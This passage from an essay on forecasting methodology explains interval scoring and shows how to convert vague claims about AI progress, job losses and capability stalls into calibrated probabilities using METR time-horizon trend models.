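Brier scores work for yes-or-no questions. For ranges, Castle and colleagues describe the score that M4 used, which adds the width of the range to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range.

Suppose Ana forecasts a horizon of 40 to 80 hours, a range one doubling wide, and Ben forecasts 20 to 160 hours, a range three doublings wide. If the result is 60 hours, Ana scores 1 and Ben scores 3, and lower is better. If the result is 160 hours, Ana misses by one doubling, which adds 10 to her score and brings it to 11, while Ben still scores 3. A forecaster gets the best average score by giving a range that matches their actual uncertainty.

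Forecasters can't build a track record on AGI, because it can arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose forecasting tournaments with standardized questions about milestones 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark progress. A track record still takes years to build, and accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones.

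### "AI will do month-long projects by 2027, so half of office jobs will go"

This sentence combines a test result, real work, use by firms and employment, and treats the last as if it followed from the first.

"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, so we choose the end. We can take "month-long" to mean 167 working hours, as METR does. "Do" needs a success rate, and at 50% the horizon has to double 2.6 times in 13 months. The random-walk formula with K at one doubling gives a chance of 81% with the undamped trend, 58% with φ at 0.8 and 23% with the halved trend. The forecast should report all three figures. At an 80% success rate, assuming the 80% horizon is now 5.4 hours, the chance is 12% undamped and 3% with φ at 0.8, so the choice of success rate can change the answer from "probably" to "almost certainly not".

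If we take 58% and allow one chance in ten that METR has no usable measurement, the forecast falls to 52%. The later forecasts concern real work, use and jobs, for which there is no comparable formula:

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| METR estimates a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours for a model released to the public before 2028 | 52% |
| Clients accept at least half of the month-long software projects that AI completes alone in an independent study of 50 or more, using models released before 2030 | 50% |
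| A representative survey finds that US workers use AI for at least 15% of their working hours in 2029 | 40% |
| US white-collar employment is at least 10% lower in December 2030 than in January 2025 | 10% |
| US white-collar employment is at least 50% lower over the same period | Under 1% |

Only the first probability is calculated. The second assumes that AI performance on checkable real work trails performance on the tests by one to two years, and it becomes void if nobody runs such a study. The others are judgements that a reader can replace without changing the rest. The employment forecasts also need a fixed list of occupations from official statistics. To halve by December 2030, employment would have to shrink by about 16% a year from now on, whereas the expert panel's median forecast was 2% growth.

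We replace the word "so" with two conditional forecasts. We might give a 10% fall in employment a 15% chance if AI passes the study of real projects and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If AI has a 50% chance of passing, these average to the 10% probability in the table. Anyone who thinks capable AI leads directly to job losses should put the two probabilities much further apart.

Finally, the forecast needs a trigger for reviewing the trend. With φ at 0.8, the best horizon should be about 80 hours by the end of June 2027. A result below 40 hours or above 160 would happen by chance only about one time in five, so it should prompt a review, but it shouldn't by itself change the forecast for jobs.

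### "All exponentials end, so AI will soon stall"

The opening words are true but contain no date. They were just as true in 2019, and METR's time horizon has doubled more than 15 times since then. To make a forecast, we need to define "soon", "AI" and "stall".

Let "soon" mean by the end of 2028, and let "AI" mean METR's 50% horizon for public models. A stall should be different from a return to the old pace. If the horizon doubles every seven months from now on, it will be about 320 hours at the end of 2028. If it doubles only once a year, it will be about 114 hours, and anything lower can count as a stall. The same formula gives these probabilities:

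| Best horizon at the end of 2028 | Undamped | Damped, φ = 0.8 | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 320 hours (slower than the old trend) | 2% | 20% | 52% |
| Below 114 hours (a stall) | 0.2% | 4% | 20% |

The undamped figures are too confident because they assume that the recent pace is the right average and don't allow for changes in its causes. But someone who gives a stall a 50% probability needs a more specific reason than that exponential growth eventually ends. They should name a mechanism and a sign of it, such as a fall in the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2027, and say how likely a stall is with and without that fall.

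The forecast also has to rule out a false stall. A chart limited to METR's old tasks would have looked like a plateau, so a low reading should count only if the test still contains enough tasks that the best models fail. A high reading could disprove the prediction of a stall, as defined here, before the forecast period ends. At 3.6 months per doubling, public models would pass 114 hours in July 2027, almost a year and a half before the end of that period.
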